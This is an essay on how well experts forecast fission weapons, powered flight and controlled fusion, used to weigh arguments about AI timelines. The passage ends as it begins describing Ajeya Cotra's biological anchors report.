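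In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product they had taken for radium was barium, whose atoms are only a little more than half as heavy as uranium's. They were sure of their chemistry but called the conclusion a drastic step that contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result over Christmas. A uranium nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid, and an extra neutron can stretch it until the electric repulsion between its two ends tears it apart. Frisch named this process fission. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts for the most energetic chemical reactions.

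When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and said "Oh, what fools we have been!" In California, Robert Oppenheimer tried to prove to a colleague that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

Badash and colleagues explain that fission came as such a surprise because nobody before 1939 was prepared to believe that an atom could break into large pieces. Even the optimists expected atomic energy to come from making known processes more efficient. The sceptics were therefore right about every process they considered, and the optimists had no good reason for expecting the outcome they correctly predicted. No trend in accelerator performance would have helped either side predict fission.

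### Fermi's "remote possibility"

The discovery of fission did not establish that a chain reaction was possible, because nobody had yet shown that a splitting nucleus releases neutrons. By early 1939 Szilard and Fermi had both moved to New York. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret from Germany, and Fermi disagreed. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts that when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

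Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about what to do, because Fermi was worried about exaggerating and Szilard about being unprepared.

Fermi's estimate of 10% was reasonable given that he had not yet observed neutrons from fission. The later success of the chain reaction does not prove him wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. His mistake was to treat 10% as close to zero when the possible result was a weapon that could destroy a city.

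Frisch also doubted that a chain reaction was possible because, he thought, it would already have destroyed the uranium deposits in the ground. Like Rutherford in 1919, he was arguing from what he had never seen happen in nature. But the survival of natural ore doesn't show whether a chain reaction can occur in uranium that engineers have purified and arranged in ways that are very unlikely to occur in the ground.

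In March and April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York settled the main question by showing that each fission released more than one neutron on average. The estimates were 3.5 in Paris and 2 in New York, and the correct figure is about 2.5. Fermi now agreed to delay publication, but the French group published on 22 April. Two days later, chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. By 29 April, officials in Berlin had held a conference and decided to secure all the uranium in Germany.

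### Critical mass

A chain reaction continues only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material before causing a fission, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Fission happens throughout the volume of a sphere, which grows with the cube of the radius, while neutrons escape through the surface, which grows only with the square. A larger sphere therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical radius, fission produces exactly as many neutrons as are lost, and the mass of a sphere that size is the critical mass. The reaction dies out in a smaller sphere and grows exponentially in a larger one.

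In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated a critical mass of about 40 tonnes for uranium oxide, which no aircraft could carry. Szilard wrote in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but that a boat could easily carry it. The letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in August also described a bomb that a ship could bring into a port.

According to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), Perrin's method was correct, though one of his assumptions was not the best. The bigger problem was that a lump of natural uranium cannot explode, however large it is. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting once they have slowed a little. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the same element with a different mass) that Bohr had identified in February 1939 as the one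 that slow neutrons split.

Mixing the uranium with a light material such as carbon or water can slow the neutrons enough to make them more effective at causing fission. This is useful in a reactor but not in a bomb, because each step of the chain reaction then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. The bomb would burst and the reaction would stop after releasing little more energy than an ordinary explosive.

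Pure uranium-235 would avoid both problems, but Bohr thought nobody could separate enough of it. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by only about 1%. In April 1939 he told colleagues that a bomb would require "the entire efforts of a country".

British interest was also fading. In April 1939 the physicist George Thomson had persuaded the government to look into Belgian uranium supplies. He gave a power source only even odds, however, and thought an explosive much less likely. He then tried to start a chain reaction in ordinary uranium oxide, but by early 1940 he had given up the work as a wartime project. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb.

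### A wrong number and a correct forecast

Around February 1940 Frisch, by then at the University of Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, answered in a few steps:

1. They assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a nucleus causes fission, and that each nucleus presents a target of 10^-23 square centimetres, its "cross-section".
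2. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a neutron would then travel an average of 2.6 cm before hitting a nucleus.
3. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
4. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and weighs about 600 grams.

The neutrons in such a sphere do not need to slow down, so the reaction is extremely fast. Frisch and Peierls estimated that the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second. At that rate, a single neutron could multiply into about 2.6 × 10^24, the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235, in less than a quarter of a millionth of a second, before the metal had time to fly apart completely. They calculated that a 5 kg bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

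Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure for the critical mass as about 46 kg, which is about 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed traces their error to the value they used for the cross-section, which was too large. No one had measured the cross-section for fast neutrons, because there was no usable sample of uranium-235.

The error in the radius was much smaller than the error in the mass. The correct radius is about 8.4 cm, four times their figure, and a sphere with four times the radius has 64 times the volume. Most of the remaining difference in mass comes from the density of uranium metal, which is closer to 19 grams per cubic centimetre than the 15 they used. In their model, the critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so the mass is inversely proportional to the cube of the cross-section, which they had to guess.

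| Estimate | Material | Critical mass | Light enough for an aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin, 1939 | Natural uranium oxide | About 40 tonnes | No |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Pure uranium-235 | 0.6 kg | Yes |
| Modern figure | Pure uranium-235 | About 46 kg | Yes |

The forecast was correct despite the error because an aircraft can carry either 0.6 kg or 46 kg. The decision depended on whether the amount was small enough to carry and produce, not on the exact mass. Perrin's method was good, but he had applied it to a material that could not explode. Frisch and Peierls considered the right material, although they used a wrong number in their calculation.

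Once a few kilograms of uranium-235 seemed to be enough, the main uncertainty became whether a factory could separate that much. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 100,000 tubes, each 150 cm long, could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kg about fifteen months. The error made the project look much quicker than it was, but fifteen months was still short enough to matter in a long war.

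They were also somewhat lucky. If their cross-section had been wrong enough that the true radius was ten times their estimate, the critical mass would have been 600 kg. The same factory would have needed more than 16 years to produce that much, and the memorandum could have led to an expensive project that produced no bomb during the war.

### From the memorandum to the bomb

The memorandum reached Tizard, who asked Thomson to set up a committee. Thomson had just given up on uranium, but the committee he led revived work on it. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees from enemy territory, but they served as consultants. The committee's final report, in the summer of 1941, strongly influenced the American programme.

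Badash and colleagues note that when war broke out, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to nuclear fission. In 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, worked on reactors. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* finds that he apparently did not calculate the critical mass of a bomb until August 1945, after hearing about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England.

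The German judgement that a bomb could not be built in time was largely correct, though people often treat it as a failure of foresight. Even the United States, with far more money and no bombing raids on its factories, did not test a bomb until two months after Germany surrendered. The judgement was also partly self-fulfilling, because a government that expects no bomb in time will not pay for the factories that could produce one.

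The American effort became the Manhattan Project in 1942. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work, so its leaders paid for several at once:

- **Gaseous diffusion** pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly faster.
- **Electromagnetic separation** sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the heavier ones follow a wider curve.
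- **Thermal diffusion** relied on a temperature difference to concentrate the lighter isotope. The version that Frisch and Peierls had proposed used a gas and did not work for uranium, but a liquid version did.
- **Centrifuges** spun the gas to separate it by weight. The project dropped this method before it reached full production.

Separating uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion was difficult because the molecules containing the two isotopes have masses of 349 and 352, so the lighter ones move only about 0.4% faster. Even with perfect barriers, the gas would have to pass through about 1,700 stages to enrich natural uranium to 90% uranium-235. In the end, thermal and gaseous diffusion each partly enriched the uranium, and electromagnetic separation completed the enrichment.

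The project also pursued a route that avoided isotope separation. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it eventually turns into plutonium, which can also explode. Plutonium is a different element, so ordinary chemistry can separate it from uranium.

This route required a working reactor. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental "piles" of uranium and graphite, first in New York and then in Chicago. They could measure how close each pile came to a self-sustaining reaction, so they knew they were making progress before they succeeded. They achieved the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Anderson, a member of the team, later pointed out that Szilard had invented the chain reaction eight years before Fermi produced one.

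The first bomb, which used plutonium, exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and then a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

Badash and colleagues put the cost of the bomb at $2 billion, more than 300,000 times the first military funding of $6,000 in early 1940. They suggest that history might have been different if anyone had predicted that cost. Bohr's 1939 estimate of the difficulty was much better than most. He was right that a bomb would need a huge national effort, but he did not expect any country to make that effort.

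### What Stuart Russell draws from the case

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this history to argue against confident claims that advanced AI is far away. His *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) responded to sceptics including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that advanced AI might take centuries. Russell pointed out that Szilard had his idea the day after Rutherford's speech, so an expert may sometimes call something impossible only hours before someone has the insight that makes it possible. He added that this does not prove that AI will end the world.

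Russell was replying to a discussion that began with Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that people who are accelerating cannot conclude that they will arrive soon if they don't know the terrain ahead. This is a fair objection to predicting an early date from rapid progress alone, but it applies equally to Brooks, who cannot know that the destination is centuries away without knowing the terrain.

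The history supports Russell's main point. Rutherford, Bohr and Einstein knew as much about the subject as anyone, but their doubts were a poor guide to the next twelve years. They judged the methods they knew, and the solution came from a process nobody had imagined. This is a good reason to distrust an AI expert who concludes that superintelligence will take a century because current methods will not work.

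Experts also overestimated how long it would take to build a weapon once they had the missing discovery, fission. Badash and colleagues report that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if a weapon was possible, the next generation would have to build it. The first one was built within six and a half years of the discovery.

But "hours" is misleading. An NZ Herald article reporting Russell's argument states that Szilard "worked out how to do it" the day after the speech, although he had only worked out what kind of reaction to look for. It took more than five years to find an element that would work, and almost twelve to build a bomb. Szilard himself had almost given up by the end of 1938. Someone who learned of his idea in 1933 would have had good reason to reject "never", but no basis for predicting 1945.

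Rutherford's speech is famous partly because he turned out to be wrong. A fair test of expert scepticism must include the dismissals that turned out to be right, which people have less reason to remember. It must also include failed optimism. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In January 1933 a headline based on remarks by the president of MIT said that science was ready to harness the atom's "vast force", using the accelerators that Rutherford correctly dismissed eight months later.

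Nuclear physics also had a much better theory than AI has. Physicists could calculate how much energy atoms held before anyone could release it. After the discovery of fission, two physicists estimated from a handful of numbers how much uranium a bomb would need. They were wrong by a factor of 77, but they knew which quantities mattered, and better measurements could correct the estimate. Nobody has a comparable equation for how much computation a superintelligence needs, or a proof that computation is the right quantity to measure.

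The chain reaction also had a clear threshold. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Physicists could measure how far they were from this threshold. AI researchers can measure performance on many tasks, but they do not know which test score would mean that superintelligence is near. The closest parallel is the point at which AI systems doing AI research begin to speed up that research, which is much harder to measure than neutrons in a reactor.

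The wartime budget was once another important difference between the bomb and AI. The United States spent $2 billion on the bomb, well over $30 billion in today's money, because it was at war and feared that Germany would build one first. Without the war, the factories might have been built much later, even with the same physics. This difference matters less now because private AI companies are already spending sums of this size in peacetime, and they also fear that a rival will get there first.

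How useful the case is for predicting when superintelligence will arrive depends on which stage AI has reached. If AI is where nuclear physics was in 1933, still missing a discovery that nobody can describe, the history gives no useful estimate of the wait. If it is where nuclear physics was in 1940, with the basic process known and mostly engineering left, the remaining work could take only a few years, provided that somebody pays for it. Physicists could tell these two situations apart only after Hahn and Strassmann had found the barium.

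## Powered flight and controlled fusion

Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, and the Sun shows that hydrogen can fuse and release energy. Engineers in both fields therefore had an existence proof, as AI developers have in the brain. Yet forecasters were too pessimistic about flight and too optimistic about fusion. In 1901 a leading astronomer argued that a flying machine could not carry a man without some new metal or new force, and two years later the Wright brothers flew without either. In the 1950s physicists expected to control fusion within about twenty years, but in 2026 there was still no fusion power plant.

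### Newcomb's argument against large flying machines

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article for *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known scientists in America, used geometry to argue that larger flying machines are harder to keep in the air. If one machine is twice as large as another of the same design in every dimension, it has eight times the volume, and so the weight, but only four times the wing area. Each square metre of its wings must therefore hold up twice as much. A bigger engine does not make up for this, because by Newcomb's reckoning its power grows less than eightfold.

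Newcomb concluded that the first flying machine to work would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would require something like a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton.

The geometry is correct. The Wrights saw the same effect as boys, when they built larger copies of a toy helicopter and the bigger ones flew worse. Newcomb wrongly assumed that designers would keep the same design as they built bigger machines. In an essay from late 1903, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he stated this condition himself, writing that the law holds for a machine that grows "without changing its model".

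Designers can change the model, for example by stretching cloth over a light wooden frame and bracing two wings against each other with wires, which makes the whole structure stiff even though its parts are flimsy. The Wrights' 1901 glider, which they were flying a few weeks before Newcomb's article appeared, weighed about 100 pounds and had 308 square feet of wing, or about 1.6 kg per square metre. The imaginary metal sheet that Newcomb thought flight required would have weighed 2.5 kg per square metre.

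Lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes about 41% faster. In the 1903 essay, Newcomb accepted that a flat wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, but he objected that the pilot could never land, because once he stopped he would fall "a dead mass". Glider pilots had been landing without engines for years, and the Wrights alone had done so nearly a thousand times in the autumn of 1902. Their first powered machine had much larger wings than Newcomb's example and flew at only about 50 feet a second.

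Some of Newcomb's reasoning was better than this. He wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", because a bird has muscles unlike any motor and does not have to carry a pilot. This is a fair warning that an existence proof from nature shows only that something is possible under nature's conditions. He also denied that past wonders make every other wonder likely. Congress had paid for an expedition to make rain in Texas with dynamite, and Newcomb rightly said this was no more sensible than using dynamite to raise the tide in New York Harbor.

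Newcomb was wrong when he wrote that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention"; it needed better measurements and a way to steer. In 1911, after the aviator Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's claim that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

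### A million years, or fifty

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Langley had spent more than $50,000 of government money on it. Two days later the *New York Times* ran an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the passage in full.

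This reverses the evolutionary argument for AI. Moravec took evolution's success as a sign that engineers would succeed too, while the editorial writer assumed that engineers are a thousand times slower than evolution, giving as his only reason that a machine is passive matter. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. Its tone is mocking, so the figure hardly counts as a serious forecast, although people often cite it as one.

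Wilbur Wright's own forecast is more interesting, because he knew more about gliding than almost anyone. In August 1901 he and his brother Orville left their camp near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, so discouraged that they doubted they would continue. Accounts differ on what Wilbur then predicted:

- In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, according to *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur said that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years.
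- *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page about the 1901 glider, quotes Wilbur as saying that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime".
- The same page traces the thousand years to Orville's later memory of the conversation.

All of these are recollections. The Paris speech is the most reliable because it is dated and in Wilbur's own words. He was 34 in 1901, so fifty years and "not within our lifetime" mean roughly the same thing. The thousand-year version, which *If Anyone Builds It* repeats, is probably an exaggeration. Wilbur told his Paris audience that the experience had made him reluctant to make predictions.

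### What the wind tunnel changed

Wilbur's gloom had a specific cause. As NASA explains, the 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift that the brothers had calculated. They had used the standard formula:

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *S* is the wing area, *V* is the speed of the air, *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and *k* gives the pressure of moving air on a flat plate. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, but the Wrights worked out from their own flights that it was closer to 0.0033, and NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. This correction lowers the predicted lift by a third. The glider had produced only a third of the predicted lift, so their values of *C* must also have been about double the correct values for their wings. They had taken those values from the tables of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, who had measured a wing of a different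 shape.

In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. Inside it, a balance made from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades compared the force on a small steel wing with the force on a flat plate in the same airflow. Since they needed only the ratio of the two forces, they did not have to know the exact wind speed. They tried between 100 and 200 model wings, then studied about 30 in detail, changing one feature at a time, and by December they had the best wing data in the world.

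With these data they could design an aeroplane on paper:

1. Choose a total weight and calculate the wing area and speed that will lift it.
2. Look up the air resistance of those wings at that speed.
3. Calculate how much engine power the propellers need to overcome the resistance.

In a 1908 article for The Century magazine, the Wrights wrote that their tables had made designing the wings "an easy matter". They treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, and their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved. Their first design for the aircraft weighed 600 pounds with the pilot and needed eight horsepower. The finished engine was more powerful than they had expected, so they could add 150 pounds of strengthening.

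Before the wind tunnel, nobody could tell from a drawing whether a machine would fly. Wind tunnel tests let the Wrights calculate what engine they needed, and their mechanic built it in six weeks.

Control was the other half of the problem. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, Wilbur said that balance and steering were the main obstacle left. To solve this, the brothers let the pilot twist the wings, and in 1902 they added a movable rudder. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. It took them until September 1905 to stop the machine from tipping over in some turns.

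Wilbur Wright became pessimistic about flight only 28 months before the first one. He had used wrong numbers from a book, and when his glider performed poorly, he concluded that flight was much further off than it was. Frisch and Peierls also used a wrong number, but theirs made the bomb look easier to build. An outsider in 1901 would have had even less chance of predicting the 1903 flight. The inventor Hiram Maxim had given up after spending $100,000, a machine funded by the French government had failed, and two leading glider pilots had died. The Wrights changed the outlook with a few months of work in a bicycle shop, and few people knew about it.

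### Why the Sun is a poor guide to reactors

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones, as when hydrogen becomes helium, the reaction whose energy Aston calculated. Nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. The fuel must therefore be extremely hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Fission doesn't require such heat, and physicists built a working reactor within four years of discovering it.

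Gravity holds the Sun's plasma together, and the reaction can be very slow because there is so much fuel. An average proton in the core takes billions of years to fuse. A cubic metre of the core gives off about 270 watts, roughly as much as a compost heap of the same size. A power station that needs 3 billion watts of heat would have to hold 11 million cubic metres of this plasma, a cube more than 200 metres on each side, without the Sun's gravity to keep it in place.

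Engineers therefore use a fuel that reacts much faster, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They have to heat it to about 150 million degrees, ten times the temperature of the Sun's core, and either hold it with magnets or crush it with lasers. The Sun is not evidence that magnets or lasers can do this well enough. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, use the same fuel, but a fission bomb has to set them off.

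*Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) infers from stars and bombs that people will eventually control fusion, because whatever the laws of physics allow can be done. The Niagara Falls example is a good reason to doubt that rule. Even if the rule is true, it doesn't imply a date, and the same text calls the path long and full of obstacles. Stars are also less useful to inventors than birds were, because nobody can copy a star's gravity the way Lilienthal could copy the curve of a wing.

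### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, worked out how well a reactor must hold its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the resulting Lawson criterion. It relates the energy gain of a plasma to its density *n*, its temperature *T* and its energy confinement time *τ*, which measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. For deuterium and tritium, the simplest version takes four steps:

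1. Half the nuclei are deuterium and half are tritium, so each cubic metre produces *n*²*R*/4 reactions a second, where *R* measures how readily the two fuse at a given temperature.
2. A neutron carries four fifths of the energy of each reaction out of the plasma. A helium nucleus keeps the other fifth, *E*, inside, where it heats the fuel.
3. The plasma holds 3*nT* of heat per cubic metre (with *T* in units of energy) and loses it at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*.
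4. The plasma keeps itself hot, which physicists call ignition, if the heating at least equals the loss. This means that *n*²*RE*/4 ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*, or *nτ* ≥ 12*T*/(*RE*).

Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product, *nTτ*, which must be at least 12*T*²/(*RE*). At the temperatures that matter, *R* grows roughly with the square of *T*, so the target stays almost the same. Researchers can therefore compare very different machines by a single number.

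Density times temperature is proportional to pressure, so physicists can also express the triple product as pressure multiplied by time. Ignition in a magnetic machine takes about 8 bar-seconds. A plasma at eight times atmospheric pressure that keeps its heat for one second would be enough.

*Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) gives the best results in these units:

| Year | Best result (bar-seconds) |
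|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.000003 |
| 1970 | 0.0003 |
| 1980 | 0.02 |
| 1997 | 4 |

This is a more than millionfold improvement in 37 years, or a doubling about every 1.8 years. A forecaster who extrapolated the 1960–1980 trend would have expected 8 bar-seconds in about 1994. In 1997 the best machine was within a factor of two of that, so the forecast looked nearly right. But no magnetic machine clearly beat the late-1990s results over the next quarter century.

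### Fusion forecasts from 1955 to 2022

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Physicists could already calculate the energy in the fuel accurately, but they had to build machines to learn how fast a hot plasma would leak out of a magnetic field.

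In January 1958 the team at Harwell announced that ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine, was producing neutrons, apparently from fusion in a hot plasma. John Cockcroft, who had split lithium with Walton in 1932 and now directed the laboratory, said he was 90% certain of this explanation. Further tests showed that electric fields in the unstable plasma had accelerated some nuclei, whose collisions produced the neutrons. A hotter plasma would not have produced much more energy in this way, so the neutrons were not evidence of progress towards a reactor. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

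Later forecasts were no more accurate. The 1960 figure in the table below comes from *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021). *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) gives the forecast for ITER, an international reactor project, and Manheimer's *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) gives the companies' promises.

| Forecast | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: a method for controlling fusion | By 1975 | First net energy from a fuel target in 2022 |
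| A 1960 report: about 250 fusion plants in Europe | 1980 | None |
| Tri Alpha (now TAE): a working commercial reactor | 2015 to 2020 | None |
| Helion: scientific breakeven | 2017 | Missed |
| Lockheed, 2014: a small prototype | 2019 | None |
| ITER, mid-2000s: fusion electricity on the grid | Within 30 years | Still open |

Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so every promise to have one by a date now past was wrong. That is true even though Manheimer, who compiled the list, is a sceptic who expects all the private companies to fail and so had a motive to pick bad forecasts.

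Scientific breakeven, which Helion had promised for 2017, is the point at which fusion releases as much energy as reaches the fuel. The National Ignition Facility in California, which the US government built mainly for nuclear weapons research, was the first to pass that point. The facility fires 192 laser beams at a capsule the size of a peppercorn. Its managers had aimed for ignition by 2012, a goal that computer simulations supported, but the capsules imploded less evenly than the simulations had predicted.

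The laboratory succeeded on 5 December 2022, ten years late. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion produced. If a power station turned 40% of its heat into electricity, each shot with those lasers would have to release 750 megajoules to replace the electricity they used, about 240 times what the 2022 shot released.

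### Money, size and neutrons

The triple product measures only whether the plasma can produce enough energy. Wurzel and Hsu call the Lawson criterion one of many equally important factors in whether a design can become a commercial power source. Their 2025 paper, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, added a plot of energy gain against date, but the plot also leaves out the cost of the plant and how long its parts last.

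Fusing deuterium and tritium releases neutrons that damage the reactor's walls, so engineers must find materials that can withstand them. Tritium is also radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and hardly exists in nature, so a power plant would have to make its own by exposing lithium to neutrons. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) says that no fusion machine has ever run with any neutron load on its walls. This is a slight exaggeration, since the JET machine in England produced 59 megajoules from this fuel in 2021, but that run lasted only five seconds and a power plant must run for years.

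Many fusion researchers blame the delay on money. In 1976 US officials drew up plans with different budgets. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* puts the most ambitious at about $9 billion a year for 11 years, a medium one at $4.5 billion a year for 14 years and a slow one at $3 billion a year for 26 years. The actual budget was about $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982 and $300 million to $400 million a year from 2000 to 2012. According to the 1976 plan, spending at that level would never lead to a reactor.

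The officials' dates therefore depended on money that never came, so missing them doesn't refute the forecasts. But the plans might still have failed with full funding. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications*, which attributes the delay to low funding, suggests that $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have started a fusion revolution by the turn of the century. That is $600 billion over twenty years, about six times the total cost of the fastest 1976 plan. The National Ignition Facility received its funding and still missed its date by a decade. Low funding explains part of the delay, probably a large part, but the physics and engineering were also harder than the planners expected.

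A larger plasma stays hot for longer, much as a larger sphere of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Newcomb used the same geometry to argue against large flying machines, but in fusion it favours large machines, which are expensive and take decades to build. The Wrights could test a new wing in minutes and correct a mistake the same day, while fusion researchers have often had to wait half a career to test a new design.

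Fusion researchers had an equation that defined their target and forty years of steady progress towards it, but they still predicted the wrong dates. AI forecasters have no such equation, so they have even less reason to trust a date they get by extending a trend.

### Fusion projects in 2026

*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (September 2026) reports that no experimental fusion reactor is operating after more than half a century of promises. It plots past forecasts against the year they were made, and treats any date more than 60 years ahead as a guess.

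The largest project is ITER, which 35 nations are building in southern France at a cost of at least $22 billion. It is a tokamak, a type of ring-shaped magnetic machine that Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It was originally scheduled to produce its first plasma in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium to 2039. ITER will not generate electricity even then. The National Ignition Facility has improved faster, and by April 2025 it had released 8.6 megajoules in one shot, about four times the energy of the laser light.

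Private companies promise earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to have its SPARC tokamak running in 2025. In January 2026 it was installing the main magnets and aiming for 2027. SPARC is much smaller than ITER but uses new superconductors that produce a magnetic field more than twice as strong. For a given design, the fusion power from each cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives 16 times as much.

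*Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* calls fusion on the grid within about ten years a "pipe dream" and compares today's companies to firms trying to take over rocketry before the first satellite. The missed dates support this view. But much of the pessimism comes from experience with older, weaker magnets, and Newcomb went wrong by assuming the design would stay the same. Stronger magnets could make reactors smaller and quicker to build, though they do not solve the problems of wall damage and tritium. Helion, which has missed its earlier date for breakeven, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

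## The biological anchors report of 2020

AI has no equivalent of the Lawson criterion, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra looked for a rough substitute in biology. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was probably the largest funder of AI safety work. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able to afford it.

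Cotra's target was "transformative AI" (the TAI of the title), which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She thought this would take AI that could replace people in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Such a system would be closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

### The formula

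The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, and training the language model GPT-3 took a similar amount a year later.

For most of her estimates, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs in each second of experience. *H*, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well. *N* is the number of trials of this length the model needs. Experiments with existing networks suggested that *N* is about 1,700 × *P*^0.8, where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

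Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network with 3 billion parameters that performs 10^11 FLOP a second, and an hour of play for each trial. The formula gives about 65 billion trials and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had built such a model.

She estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that transformative AI would need ten times as much, since human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. A network of 2020 design on that scale would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

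Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. People learn new skills from far fewer examples than neural networks do, probably because evolution selected for fast learning over many generations, each lasting months or years. If training has to select for the same ability, each trial might also have to last months or years.

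There are also reasons to expect a short horizon. A model can learn much from predicting the next word, human teachers can reward good moves long before the outcome is known, and habits learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes and still beat people, although a game takes around twenty. The average horizon remains uncertain even if training mixes short and long trials. In one of Cotra's models, 80% of the training goes to the shortest tasks, 80% of the rest to the next shortest, and so on, which gives an average horizon of 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years.

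### Six anchors

Cotra did not choose a single analogy with biology. She used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

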